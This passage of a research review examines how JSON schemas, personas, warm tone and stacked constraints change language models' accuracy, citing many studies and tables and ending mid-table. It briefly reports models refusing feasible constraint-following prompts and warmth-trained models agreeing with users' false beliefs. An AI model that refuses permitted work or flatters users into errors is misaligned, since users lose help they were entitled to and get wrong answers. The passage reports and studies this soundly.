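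On 500 much harder math problems, Opus answered 144 (28.8%) correctly without JSON. With JSON, it got 41 of those wrong but answered 40 others correctly, which looks more like random variation than an effect of the format. Fan calls the small net loss a floor effect, but Opus had 144 correct answers to lose. Headroom may therefore help explain some losses, but a model's accuracy isn't a reliable measure of its headroom.

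### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found no format tax in Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points when the prompt asked for a format. In Fan's main experiment, its accuracy fell by 36 points. The table compares the two studies' results on competition math.

| Haiku 4.5 on competition math | Free text | JSON | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, two-field schema | 91.8% | 92.9% | 8,192 |
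| Fan, long schema | 88.7% | 52.5% | 2,048 |
| Fan, long schema with a higher limit | 88.7% | 84.0% | 8,192 |

Problem difficulty explains little of the disagreement between the two studies. Fan used only the hardest problems, while Lee and colleagues used a wider mixture, but Haiku solved about 90% of each set when JSON was not required.

The length of the schema explains much more. Fan also tried a short schema with only a reasoning field and an answer field, like the one Lee and colleagues used. Haiku scored 90.3% with the short schema and 86.0% with free text in the same batch of tests. It scored 86.0% with a medium-length schema and 55.3% with the long one. The long schema and the low token limit together caused the large loss, and either shortening the schema or raising the limit removed most of it.

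GPT-4o-mini also became less accurate as the schema got longer, falling from 58.3% with the two-field schema to 47.1% with the medium one and 36.3% with the long one. Its accuracy with the two-field schema was less than a point lower than with free text. For a tutoring service, removing fields that no software reads would be a cheaper first step than paying for a larger model.

A schema can also lower accuracy by leaving no room for reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when it had to reply with only an answer in JSON, but was 58.7% with the extra reasoning field. Forced function calling, which makes a model reply by filling in the inputs of a software tool, caused a similar failure in GPT-4o-mini. The model filled in the inputs without reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

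### Few effects in GPT-4o

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, obtained a more reassuring result with simple schemas. They had GPT-4o complete eight tasks in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, always asking for reasoning and an answer. They found no causal effect of format on accuracy in 43 of 48 scenarios.

That total counts each comparison twice because the researchers applied two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, the format had an effect in 2 of 24 comparisons, close to the roughly one expected by chance. JSON lowered the score by about 3 points on a task that tracks swapped objects, and YAML raised it by about 4 points on the task of joining last letters.

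Prompt design may explain part of the contrast with the first experiments. Yuan and colleagues describe a rebuttal by Will Kurt, who repeated those tests and found that structured output improved the results. He argued that the original comparison had given the model different prompts for free text and structured output. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by converting one template into each format.

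Their tests could still have missed some effects. GPT-4o scored at least 94% on three of the tasks without a format, so a ceiling effect could have hidden a loss of accuracy there. Another task had only 40 questions, and even a rise from 25% to 33% with JSON wasn't statistically significant. The results are good evidence that simple schemas don't greatly reduce accuracy on easy tasks, but they provide little evidence about long schemas on hard ones.

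Smaller models were more sensitive to the format. In a group of small models that included Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, the format had an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios. The largest of them, gpt-oss-20b, was among the more stable. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was also consistently resistant to it. Yuan and colleagues think that both size and design contributed, but their comparison of models from different developers can't separate the two.

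The researchers also varied the persona in these prompts, having GPT-4o solve the problems as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. This makes the experiment more like the tutoring service's situation, but they didn't report an interaction term for format and persona.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If a model has trouble reasoning and formatting together, a service can ask it for a free-text answer, then have the same model put that answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues tried this with six open models. Compared with reasoning and formatting in one reply, it significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format and lowered it in only 2.

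Small and large models both benefited from reasoning in one reply and formatting in a second. Averaged over the three tests, SmolLM3 3B, both Qwen3 models and both OLMo models scored at least as well with two replies as in free text. Qwen3 8B scored about 65% with two replies, while Qwen3 32B scored about 60% when it reasoned and formatted in one. Two replies from the 8B model would also take less computation than one from the 32B model, if the replies were of similar length.

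Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the science questions rose to 7 points above its free-text score. Simply copying an answer into the format couldn't have done that, but the second reply may have given the model a chance to finish or correct its answer. The improvement therefore overstates how much accuracy the model lost because of the format.

Many newer models can separate reasoning from formatting within one reply by writing hidden reasoning before the visible text. With hidden reasoning on, a format request changed the average accuracy of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B by less than 2 points. In each of the six open models, at most 3% of the sentences in the hidden reasoning mentioned the format. The models seem to have worked on the problem first and dealt with the format only when they began the visible reply.

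Fan also tested a prompt that told models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then convert the solution to JSON. It recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. But this prompt also used a much shorter schema than the original, which could account for some of the recovery. The closest comparison is the medium schema, which also asked for a list of steps. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% with that schema and 56.7% when it reasoned first, so reasoning first probably helped. Haiku scored 86.0% with the medium schema and 82.0% when it reasoned first, which suggests that the shorter schema alone recovered most of its lost accuracy.

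This recovery shows that a model can have enough parameters to solve a task and to follow a format, but still do badly when it has to do both at once. If SmolLM3 3B lacked the knowledge to solve a problem or write valid JSON, splitting the work in two wouldn't restore its accuracy. The loss must come from a limit on what the model can do at one time, or from writing too little working before it answers.

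The length of the replies supports the second explanation. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same questions. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer, and least likely when the length hardly changed. There is also a theoretical reason to expect very short formats to cause errors. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model limited to a fixed set of answers, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only a limited class of problems. Adding parameters doesn't remove that limit, although allowing tokens for reasoning can.

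Short replies can't explain every loss in accuracy. With the long JSON schema, GPT-4o-mini wrote more tokens than in free text (852 versus 752), but its accuracy was 26 points lower. Many of those tokens restated the problem or filled in other fields, so the model may still have done less useful reasoning. It may also have struggled to track the math and the schema at once, as the theory of superposition would predict. Final-answer accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

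Separating the jobs into two replies takes roughly twice as many tokens and makes the user wait longer. Separating them through hidden reasoning can make results worse, as it did in 11 of the 72 combinations that Lee and colleagues tested.

Hidden reasoning didn't help with writing either. Qwen3 32B lost 6.8 points of judged quality when it wrote directly in LaTeX, and 8.4 when it reasoned first. Writing the text first and then converting it to LaTeX reduced the loss to 0.5. A model can solve a math problem in hidden reasoning before it formats the answer, but an essay's quality depends on its wording, which the model still has to produce in the required format.

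## Experiments that assign a persona or a tone

Developers can assign a persona with a prompt or train it into the model's parameters. Both methods can lower accuracy in small and large models, and the loss doesn't fall steadily as parameter count grows. It can differ by 20 points between models of about the same size. A persona can also leave scores on standard tests unchanged but make a model worse at questions where the character favors a particular answer. For example, a model playing a kind tutor may be worse at correcting a discouraged student.

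### Experts, names and favorite colors

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with one-line personas on 27 tasks in math, reasoning and factual knowledge. The models ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters, with three sizes each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Some personas were experts in the subject of the question. Others had only a name, such as Gustavo, or a favorite color, neither of which should affect the answer to a math problem.

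Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did especially well when another model wrote a suitable expert persona for each question. It did not get significantly worse on any task, and with moderately specialized experts it improved on 37% of them. But Gemma 2 27B, also a fairly large model, did worse on 22% of tasks with highly specialized experts and better on only half as many.

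The benefit of these custom-written expert personas grew with model size, but larger models may simply have made better use of hints in the personas. One example of how to write them pairs a problem about the remainder of a long sum with "an expert in modular arithmetic", which names the method. Size made no significant difference for fixed personas, such as "an expert in math".

Names and colors did more harm. They had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. The scoring exaggerates this somewhat because it uses the worst result among 12 names or six colors, which tends to be low even if names and colors have no effect. If each name had an independent 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by luck, 26% of tasks would have at least one such drop. For colors the figure would be 14%, which matches the result for Qwen2.5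 3B. Luck can't explain the 59% for Llama 3.1 8B with names and Llama 3.1 70B with colors.

A regression across the nine models found no significant effect of size on the harm from names and colors. With so few models, it could have missed a modest effect, but large models can clearly be harmed too.

A larger model may even lose more accuracy because it plays a role better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried personas whose education ranged from "uneducated" to graduate level. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy tended to rise with the persona's education on 51% to 88% of tasks. Most smaller models showed no clear relation, but neither did Qwen2.5 72B, so the pattern doesn't hold for all large models. If the service replaced Professor Ada with a friendly middle-school student, a large model might do worse at math because the persona calls for it, and extra capacity can't remove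 that loss.

### Answering first and adding the persona afterwards

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies. The first told the model that irrelevant details should not affect its answer. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. The third combined the two. In the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the remedies reduced the harm from names and colors, and expert personas still did no harm. Across all nine models taken together, the remedies made expert personas less helpful and did not reduce the harm from names and colors.

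This is the study's best evidence that size helps, although it comes from two models and concerns the remedies more than the personas. The extra rules are also instructions, so the smaller models may have failed because they had more to follow at once.

With output formats, by contrast, answering first and formatting in a second reply helped both small and large models. The difference may come from the wording of the second prompt for the Professor Ada persona, which told the model to "refine" its response and to answer as if for the first time. Those instructions could lead the model to change a correct answer. A prompt to keep the answer and change only the wording might work better.

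### Accuracy and safety at 7 and 8 billion parameters

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a more consistent loss on MMLU, the test of broad knowledge. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. In their main example, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal persona, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. A Safety Monitor persona raised the share of attacks refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more of the 79 prompts.

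The accuracy loss in these figures comes from the subject experts and the safety gain from the Safety Monitor, so the experiment doesn't show a trade-off between accuracy and safety within a single persona.

The table shows results for the five smaller models, each with the persona that matched the type of question. The last two models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Without persona → with persona | MMLU accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
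|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% → 58.4% | 85.5% → 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% → 69.0% | 60.3% → 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% → 46.3% | 52.9% → 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 53.1% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 52.6% → 34.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The accuracy loss ranges from 1.4 to 22.1 points across models of almost the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues attribute much of it to training. Among the first three models, the more heavily developers had tuned a model to obey system prompts, the more accuracy it lost and the more safety it gained.

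Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 64.0% with an empty system prompt, so removing the default prompt may account for about 4 of the 22 points. With a persona describing a helpful assistant, its accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options, but its accuracy on a group of miscellaneous subjects fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, so the persona may have skewed the model's preference among the letters.

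Because the model never writes in character under this scoring method, the losses on MMLU can't come from shorter working or from keeping up a voice. In written answers, a persona can also cause reasoning errors. When asked for the chance that two dice total at least 3, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, although there is only one.

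Hu and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains a small add-on to imitate the persona's better answers and a switch that activates it only when it is likely to help. With PRISM, Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7% and its refusal rate rose to 63.7%, about half the gain from the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B kept its accuracy but became no safer. The switch activated the add-on for only about 6% of Qwen's MMLU questions, so Qwen kept its accuracy mostly by answering without the persona. PRISM therefore wouldn't help a service that needs the Professor Ada persona in every reply.

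### Personas in English and Igbo

A persona can also help a small model and hurt a much larger one. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 multiple-choice questions about the customs of the Igbo people of Nigeria and put them to models in English and Igbo. They compared prompts without a persona to prompts that assigned one of ten personas, such as a professor or a widowed woman from a particular state.

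| Accuracy, all languages together | Change in points | No persona | Average of ten personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Lite | +0.2 | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.4 | 59.8% | 70.2% |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | −5.5 | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.9 | 81.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.3 | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.6 | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.1 | 98.2% | 98.3% |

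(An eighth model, GPT-OSS 20B, lost 8.5 points, but about 60% of its replies were empty because it ran out of tokens while reasoning.)

Uzor and colleagues class GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash as frontier models, although newer models have long since overtaken both. The choice of persona changed their accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Gemini's stability may only be a ceiling effect, since it answered 98% of the questions correctly without a persona.

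All ten personas raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by at least 8 points, though the professor helped most, so the gain probably doesn't come from knowledge of Igbo life. The researchers think that a persona prompted the model to answer more carefully. The model also had more room to improve, because it did far worse in Igbo than in English.

Multiple-choice questions may miss much of a persona's effect. Without a persona, Gemini chose the right option on 97% of 59 sampled questions but gave a fully correct explanation on only 26%. Nobody tested the explanations with personas, although Professor Ada's job is mostly to explain.

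### A personality in the prompt or in the parameters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, compared prompting a model to adopt a personality with training it to do so. They used two personalities from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, Thinking, which favors logic and consistency, and Feeling, which favors empathy and personal values. The training used about 12,000 pairs of answers and taught the model to prefer the answer in each pair that fit the personality.

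Training four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to adopt a Thinking or Feeling personality hardly changed their accuracy on three standard tests. Of the 24 changes, 22 were smaller than 1.2 points. Prompting three of the models to adopt the same personalities lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in all six cases. The table also includes BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Each cell gives the points lost with Thinking and then with Feeling, and negative numbers are gains.

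| Accuracy points lost | ARC-Easy, prompted | ARC-Easy, trained | BoolQ, prompted | BoolQ, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.70 / 5.65 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.80 / −0.20 | 2.25 / −1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.95 / 2.00 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.25 | −0.30 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.85 / 1.35 | 0.05 / 0.15 | 4.05 / 3.85 | −0.20 / 0.20 |

In Qwen2.5, the accuracy loss from prompting falls by almost half on ARC-Easy between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but grows from about 0.3 points to about 4 on BoolQ. The ratio of errors with prompting to errors without it changes in the same directions, from 1.18 to 1.13 on ARC-Easy and from 1.01 to 1.28 on BoolQ.

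Training looks safer than prompting partly because it produced a weaker personality. Qwen2.5 7B initially gave the Feeling answer to 48% of the items on a 46-item questionnaire. Training raised this to 57% (four more answers), while the prompt raised it to 96% (22 more). A fair comparison would train the model until its personality was as strong as the prompted one.

The third test, GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is unreliable here because of its scoring. The Llama model trained for Thinking scored 78.5% when any number in its reply could count as the answer, but 35.0% when only the final number counted.

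Standard tests also missed the largest effects of training, which appeared when the model had to interpret what people meant. In one task, Circa, the model must decide whether an indirect reply means yes, no, yes on some condition, or something unclear. Training for Feeling lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 58.5% to 23.6%, because the model called 72% of the replies unclear, up from 24%. Training for Thinking raised its accuracy to 70.5%. A tutor needs this skill to tell whether "I guess so" means a student has understood.

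Larger models didn't consistently lose less on such tasks. In another one, CommitmentBank, the model judges whether a speaker believes a statement.

| Accuracy points lost after training for Feeling | Circa | CommitmentBank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.9 | −7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.3 | 5.6 |

The larger Qwen model seems to lose less accuracy than the smaller one, especially when the loss is measured as a share of starting accuracy. That share falls from 29% to 12% on Circa and from 28% to 8% on CommitmentBank. But training shifted the larger model's questionnaire answers by only 9 points, compared with 15 for the smaller one, so a weaker personality could explain part of the difference. The two Llama models show opposite trends on the two tasks.

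### Training a model to be warm

Warmth is closer to what the tutoring service wants from Professor Ada. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound like a close, supportive friend while keeping the same facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

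All five models became less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the version published in *Nature*, report that errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. (The abstract's larger range, 10 to 30 points, is well above these averages for plain questions.)

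Larger size didn't prevent the harm to accuracy, but we can't tell from the published averages whether it reduced that harm. The regression behind them estimates a single effect for all five models: warmth multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.53. If that held exactly for every model, one that started with 10% errors would rise to 14.5%, and one that started with 35% would rise to 45.2%. The first model's error rate would rise by less than half as many points, even though warmth had the same effect on the odds in both. GPT-4o had the lowest error rates before and after training, so a smaller rise in points would not by itself mean that warmth had less effect on its odds of an error.

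The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, fell by 8.6 points on MMLU, while the other four models scored about the same as before on both MMLU and GSM8K. This fits the early finding that small models lose more general ability during fine-tuning, but it is one result from one small model.

Two controls suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter than the original models' replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but warmth still raised errors by 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

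The harm was greater when users stated a false belief or seemed upset. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the question included a wrong answer the user believed, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. If a student writes, "I'm hopeless at fractions. I think 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5," a warm Professor Ada may be more likely to agree than a neutral one. GSM8K wouldn't measure this because its problems don't include a student's feelings or mistaken answer.

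The accuracy cost of a warm tone looks more like a conflict between targets than a lack of capacity. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns one habit also learns the other. A larger model could learn this association at least as well. Training data in which a warm speaker firmly corrects mistakes might weaken it.

The researchers also asked for warmth in the system prompt, without training the models for it. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points in Qwen2.5 32B and up to 12 in Llama 3.1 70B. Because these are the largest rises in models from two different families, the 2-point difference isn't evidence about size. Prompting generally did less harm than training, and did it less consistently. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for Thinking and Feeling on ARC-Easy. The strength of the persona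 may therefore matter more than whether a developer instills it by prompting or training.

### Personas combined with other requirements

The comparisons within model families are too few and too inconsistent to show how the persona penalty changes with model size. Larger models seem better at using a detailed expert persona or obeying a warning to ignore irrelevant details, but they can also be better at acting out a persona that is supposed to know less.

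Evidence on combined constraints is weaker still. In each prompt, Liu and colleagues told the model to adopt a personality and reminded it to follow the required output format exactly. No condition had the reminder alone, so the 4-point loss on BoolQ could come from either instruction. Uzor and colleagues tested every persona in both English and Igbo, but their persona averages pool the languages, which hides any interaction between persona and language. Ibrahim and colleagues did measure how warmth interacts with sadness and false beliefs, but these are features of the user's message, not requirements on the reply.

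Among the studies of prompted personas, the one by Ji and colleagues is closest to the tutoring service's request. They compared four sizes of Qwen3.5 using prompts that combined a role with other instructions, but they measured adherence, not accuracy.

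## Benchmarks that add constraints one after another

The tutoring service's prompt sets a persona, a tone and a format, but most experiments on formats and personas add only one requirement. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 add more, up to 80 in one prompt, but most measure only whether models follow the requirements. In the benchmark that best compares the accuracy of different sizes within a model series, larger models usually lost fewer points when constraints were added. In two of the series, though, the constraints multiplied errors by about the same factor at every size.

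### How small failures multiply

If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent, it meets all k constraints with probability p^k. A model that meets each of eight constraints 90% of the time meets all eight 43% of the time. At 97% per constraint, it meets all eight 78% of the time. A larger model could therefore almost double its joint success by being more reliable at each constraint, with no change in how the constraints interact.

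Small gains in reliability also let a model handle many more constraints. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, its chance of meeting all of them falls below half at the seventh constraint. At 97%, it falls below half at the 23rd, and at 99%, at the 69th.

This arithmetic assumes p stays the same as constraints are added. If playing Professor Ada makes a model worse at writing JSON, p falls, and joint success drops faster than the formula predicts.

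### Up to 12 constraints on a short essay

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) is the most detailed test of this arithmetic. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36, such as an exact word count, a forbidden letter or sentences in alphabetical order. Programs checked every constraint.

With eight constraints, the models met each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. If they met each constraint independently at a 41% rate, they would meet all eight 0.08% of the time, about 70 times less often. Failures therefore cluster, with some replies breaking many constraints and others breaking none.

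Part of the gap comes from averaging very different models. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5%, with three-quarters of that from GPT-5.5. The observed joint rate is still almost four times as high, so each model's failures must also tend to occur in the same responses. For example, Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of constraints when given five. If its failures were independent, it would meet all five 33% of the time, but it did so at least half the time.

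Vasileva calls the failures nearly independent because their average pairwise correlation was only 0.067. That is fair for pairs, but even weak correlations raise the chance of meeting all eight constraints. In a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) with that correlation between every pair, a language model that meets each constraint 80% of the time meets all eight 24% of the time, compared with 17% under independence.

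Some constraints fail together because they depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an essay with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a sentence-count rule and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a word. A refusal can also break many constraints at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts they failed.

Independence also doesn't explain most of the predicted decline, which comes from each constraint becoming harder to meet when others are added. GPT-5.5 met a single constraint 98.4% of the time. If it had kept that rate with eight constraints, independent failures would give a joint rate of 88%. At its actual per-constraint rate of 80.2%, they give 17%.

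This weakens Vasileva's conclusion that the collapse comes from accumulation rather than interference. A low correlation means that failing one constraint hardly changes the chance of failing another in the same reply. Each added constraint could still lower the success rate of all the others. Such a drop may not come from a lack of capacity, though, because fewer texts satisfy eight rules than one, which makes the task harder for any writer.

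The table shows how much of their single-constraint rate five of the models kept.

| Share of constraints met | One constraint | Eight constraints | Share of starting rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 82% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 41.2% | 73% |

The two Llama 3.1 models offer the cleanest comparison of sizes. The larger one has almost six times the parameters, but this didn't slow its decline as constraints were added, and its lead shrank from 6 points with one constraint to 2 with eight. Over all the feasible prompts, it met every constraint 12.4% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the smaller one.

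Vasileva claims more broadly that scale doesn't predict how well a model combines constraints. Her example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell behind the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as constraints accumulated, but Google doesn't disclose either model's size. Gemini 3.1 Pro also put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time, and when the tags were missing, the programs scored its whole reply, including any working. The missing tags may therefore explain more of its steep decline than the added constraints do.

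Token limits affected the ranking too. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, but Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. Similarly, Fan found that Claude Haiku 4.5 regained most of its lost math accuracy under a higher token limit.

A service can't rely on retries to recover the lost accuracy. Giving three models five attempts at each prompt raised their joint success by at most 22 to 24 points. Independent attempts would have added more than 50, but the models tended to make the same mistake each time. Vasileva tried two other remedies on Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Asking them to plan first made no consistent difference. Having them check and correct their replies raised joint success by 11.5 points in DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 in GPT-5.5, but not at all in Claude 4.7 Opus. Vasileva found that retries and self-correction each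 gained only one or two constraints.

### Do stronger models decline more slowly?

Two benchmarks from late 2026 seem to give conflicting results. *ComplexIF* found a similar relative decline in strong and weak models, while Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, found that a strong model declined much less than a weak one. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the benchmarks score replies and which constraints they use.

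In *ComplexIF*, a user adds one to three checkable constraints over a conversation, and the final reply passes only if it meets all of them. Most of the 14 models passed about a third as often with three constraints as with one, whether their single-constraint pass rate was 16% or 41%. The stronger models' pass rates fell by more percentage points.

If failures on each constraint were independent, a model that passes 41% of single-constraint tasks would pass 7% of those with three, and a model that passes 16% would pass 0.4%. Both models instead kept about a third of their starting rate, or about 14% and 5%, so they did better than independence predicts, the weaker one by a much larger factor.

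Task selection may explain much of this. The researchers kept a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. This filter removes more of the hard combinations than of the hard single constraints, so the remaining three-constraint tasks are easier than a random set. It could also hide a difference between strong and weak models on harder combinations.

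Increasing model size helped somewhat in *ComplexIF*. With hidden reasoning off, Qwen3.5's pass rate rose from 14.8% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 27 billion. Turning reasoning on raised the 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, about twice the gain from increasing the parameter count almost sevenfold.

In *LIFT*, models write a document from an outline, and most requirements apply to a single section. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" three times. The score is a weighted share of the requirements met, so failing one requirement lowers it only slightly. With few requirements, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano both scored close to 1. With the most requirements, GPT-5.5 stayed above 0.7 and GPT-5 nano fell to between 0.2 and 0.5.

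The averages show the same contrast. The shortfall in the last column is the distance from a perfect score of 1.

| Average score | Fewest requirements | Most requirements | Score lost | Shortfall multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short documents | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano, short documents | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5, long documents | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 4.5 |
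| GPT-5 nano, long documents | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.6 |

GPT-5.5 lost far less of its score, but its shortfall grew by a larger factor. Rounding makes the 4.5 imprecise. The stronger model's advantage therefore depends on the measure, as in the invented example of a small and a large model.

The two scoring methods can also give the same performance quite different scores. If a model has an independent 93% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements, it scores 0.93 under a method like *LIFT*'s. But it meets all 20 in only 23% of replies, and *ComplexIF* would count the rest as failures.

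The constraints differ too. *ComplexIF*'s checkable constraints are hard even one at a time, while *LIFT* relies heavily on content requirements, which the strongest models nearly always meet. A language model judges the content in *LIFT*, and its judgments match people's only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Such judges can be lenient. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues, cited in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a judge passed 65.7% of replies to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed 21.3%.

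The most useful *LIFT* result on interference comes from keeping the number of requirements in a section fixed while adding more elsewhere in the document. Each step up in load lowered the section's score by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Unrelated requirements therefore made the weaker model worse at the same section.

But both models averaged 0.71 on tasks where every requirement applied to the whole document, as persona, tone and format requirements usually do. OpenAI doesn't disclose the models' sizes, and the models come from different releases, so even the gap on the other tasks can't be attributed to parameter count.

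### Counting the rules a model can hold

The number of constraints is a crude measure of a task's difficulty because some constraints are much harder to satisfy than others. Kutomanov tried to make every constraint equally hard. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of independent rules, each replacing one word with another, and a program can determine the correct result at every position.

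GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. Even at 95% accuracy, a text that used each of 38 rules once would be entirely correct only 14% of the time if failures were independent.

These figures are precise because they come from 642,430 replacements, but they cover only one model, so they don't show whether capacity measured this way grows with model size. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov proposes using the same test to compare models and model generations, which would be a good way to find out.

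An experiment by Wang and Sun, which Kutomanov describes, suggests that it might grow. Models read a stream of updates to several named values and had to report the latest value of each. At a fixed input length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two names to track and below 5% accuracy with 46. Across models, parameter count helped predict performance, while the amount of text a model could read at once did not. A system prompt with many rules places a similar demand on a model, although remembering values isn't the same as obeying instructions.

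### Math accuracy with one to three constraints

None of these benchmarks checks whether an answer is right. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does, using MathIF, a set of 420 math problems from grade-school to competition level. A third of the problems have one added constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The constraints cover length, language, keywords, format, and fixed openings or endings. An answer counts as correct if the final result is right, whether or not the model followed the constraints.

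The table shows all 23 models. The "errors" column is the error rate with constraints divided by the rate without them, and the last column is the share of replies that met every constraint. "R1" marks models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Accuracy without constraints | With constraints | Points lost | Errors multiplied by | All constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
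| **Up to 4 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 41.0% | 32.1% | 8.8 | 1.15 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.4% | 51.2% | 11.2 | 1.30 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.1% | 58.6% | 9.5 | 1.30 | 44.1% |
| L1-Qwen 1.5B Exact | 53.8% | 42.9% | 11.0 | 1.24 | 19.8% |
| L1-Qwen 1.5B Max | 55.5% | 45.7% | 9.8 | 1.22 | 19.8% |
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 52.9% | 31.7% | 21.2 | 1.45 | 17.1% |
| DeepScaler 1.5B | 58.1% | 36.2% | 21.9 | 1.52 | 14.5% |
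| Qwen2.5 1.5B SimpleRL-Zoo | 27.1% | 22.4% | 4.8 | 1.07 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 44.1% | 44.3% | −0.2 | 1.00 | 7.6% |
| **7 to 14 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 66.4% | 3.1 | 1.10 | 37.9% |
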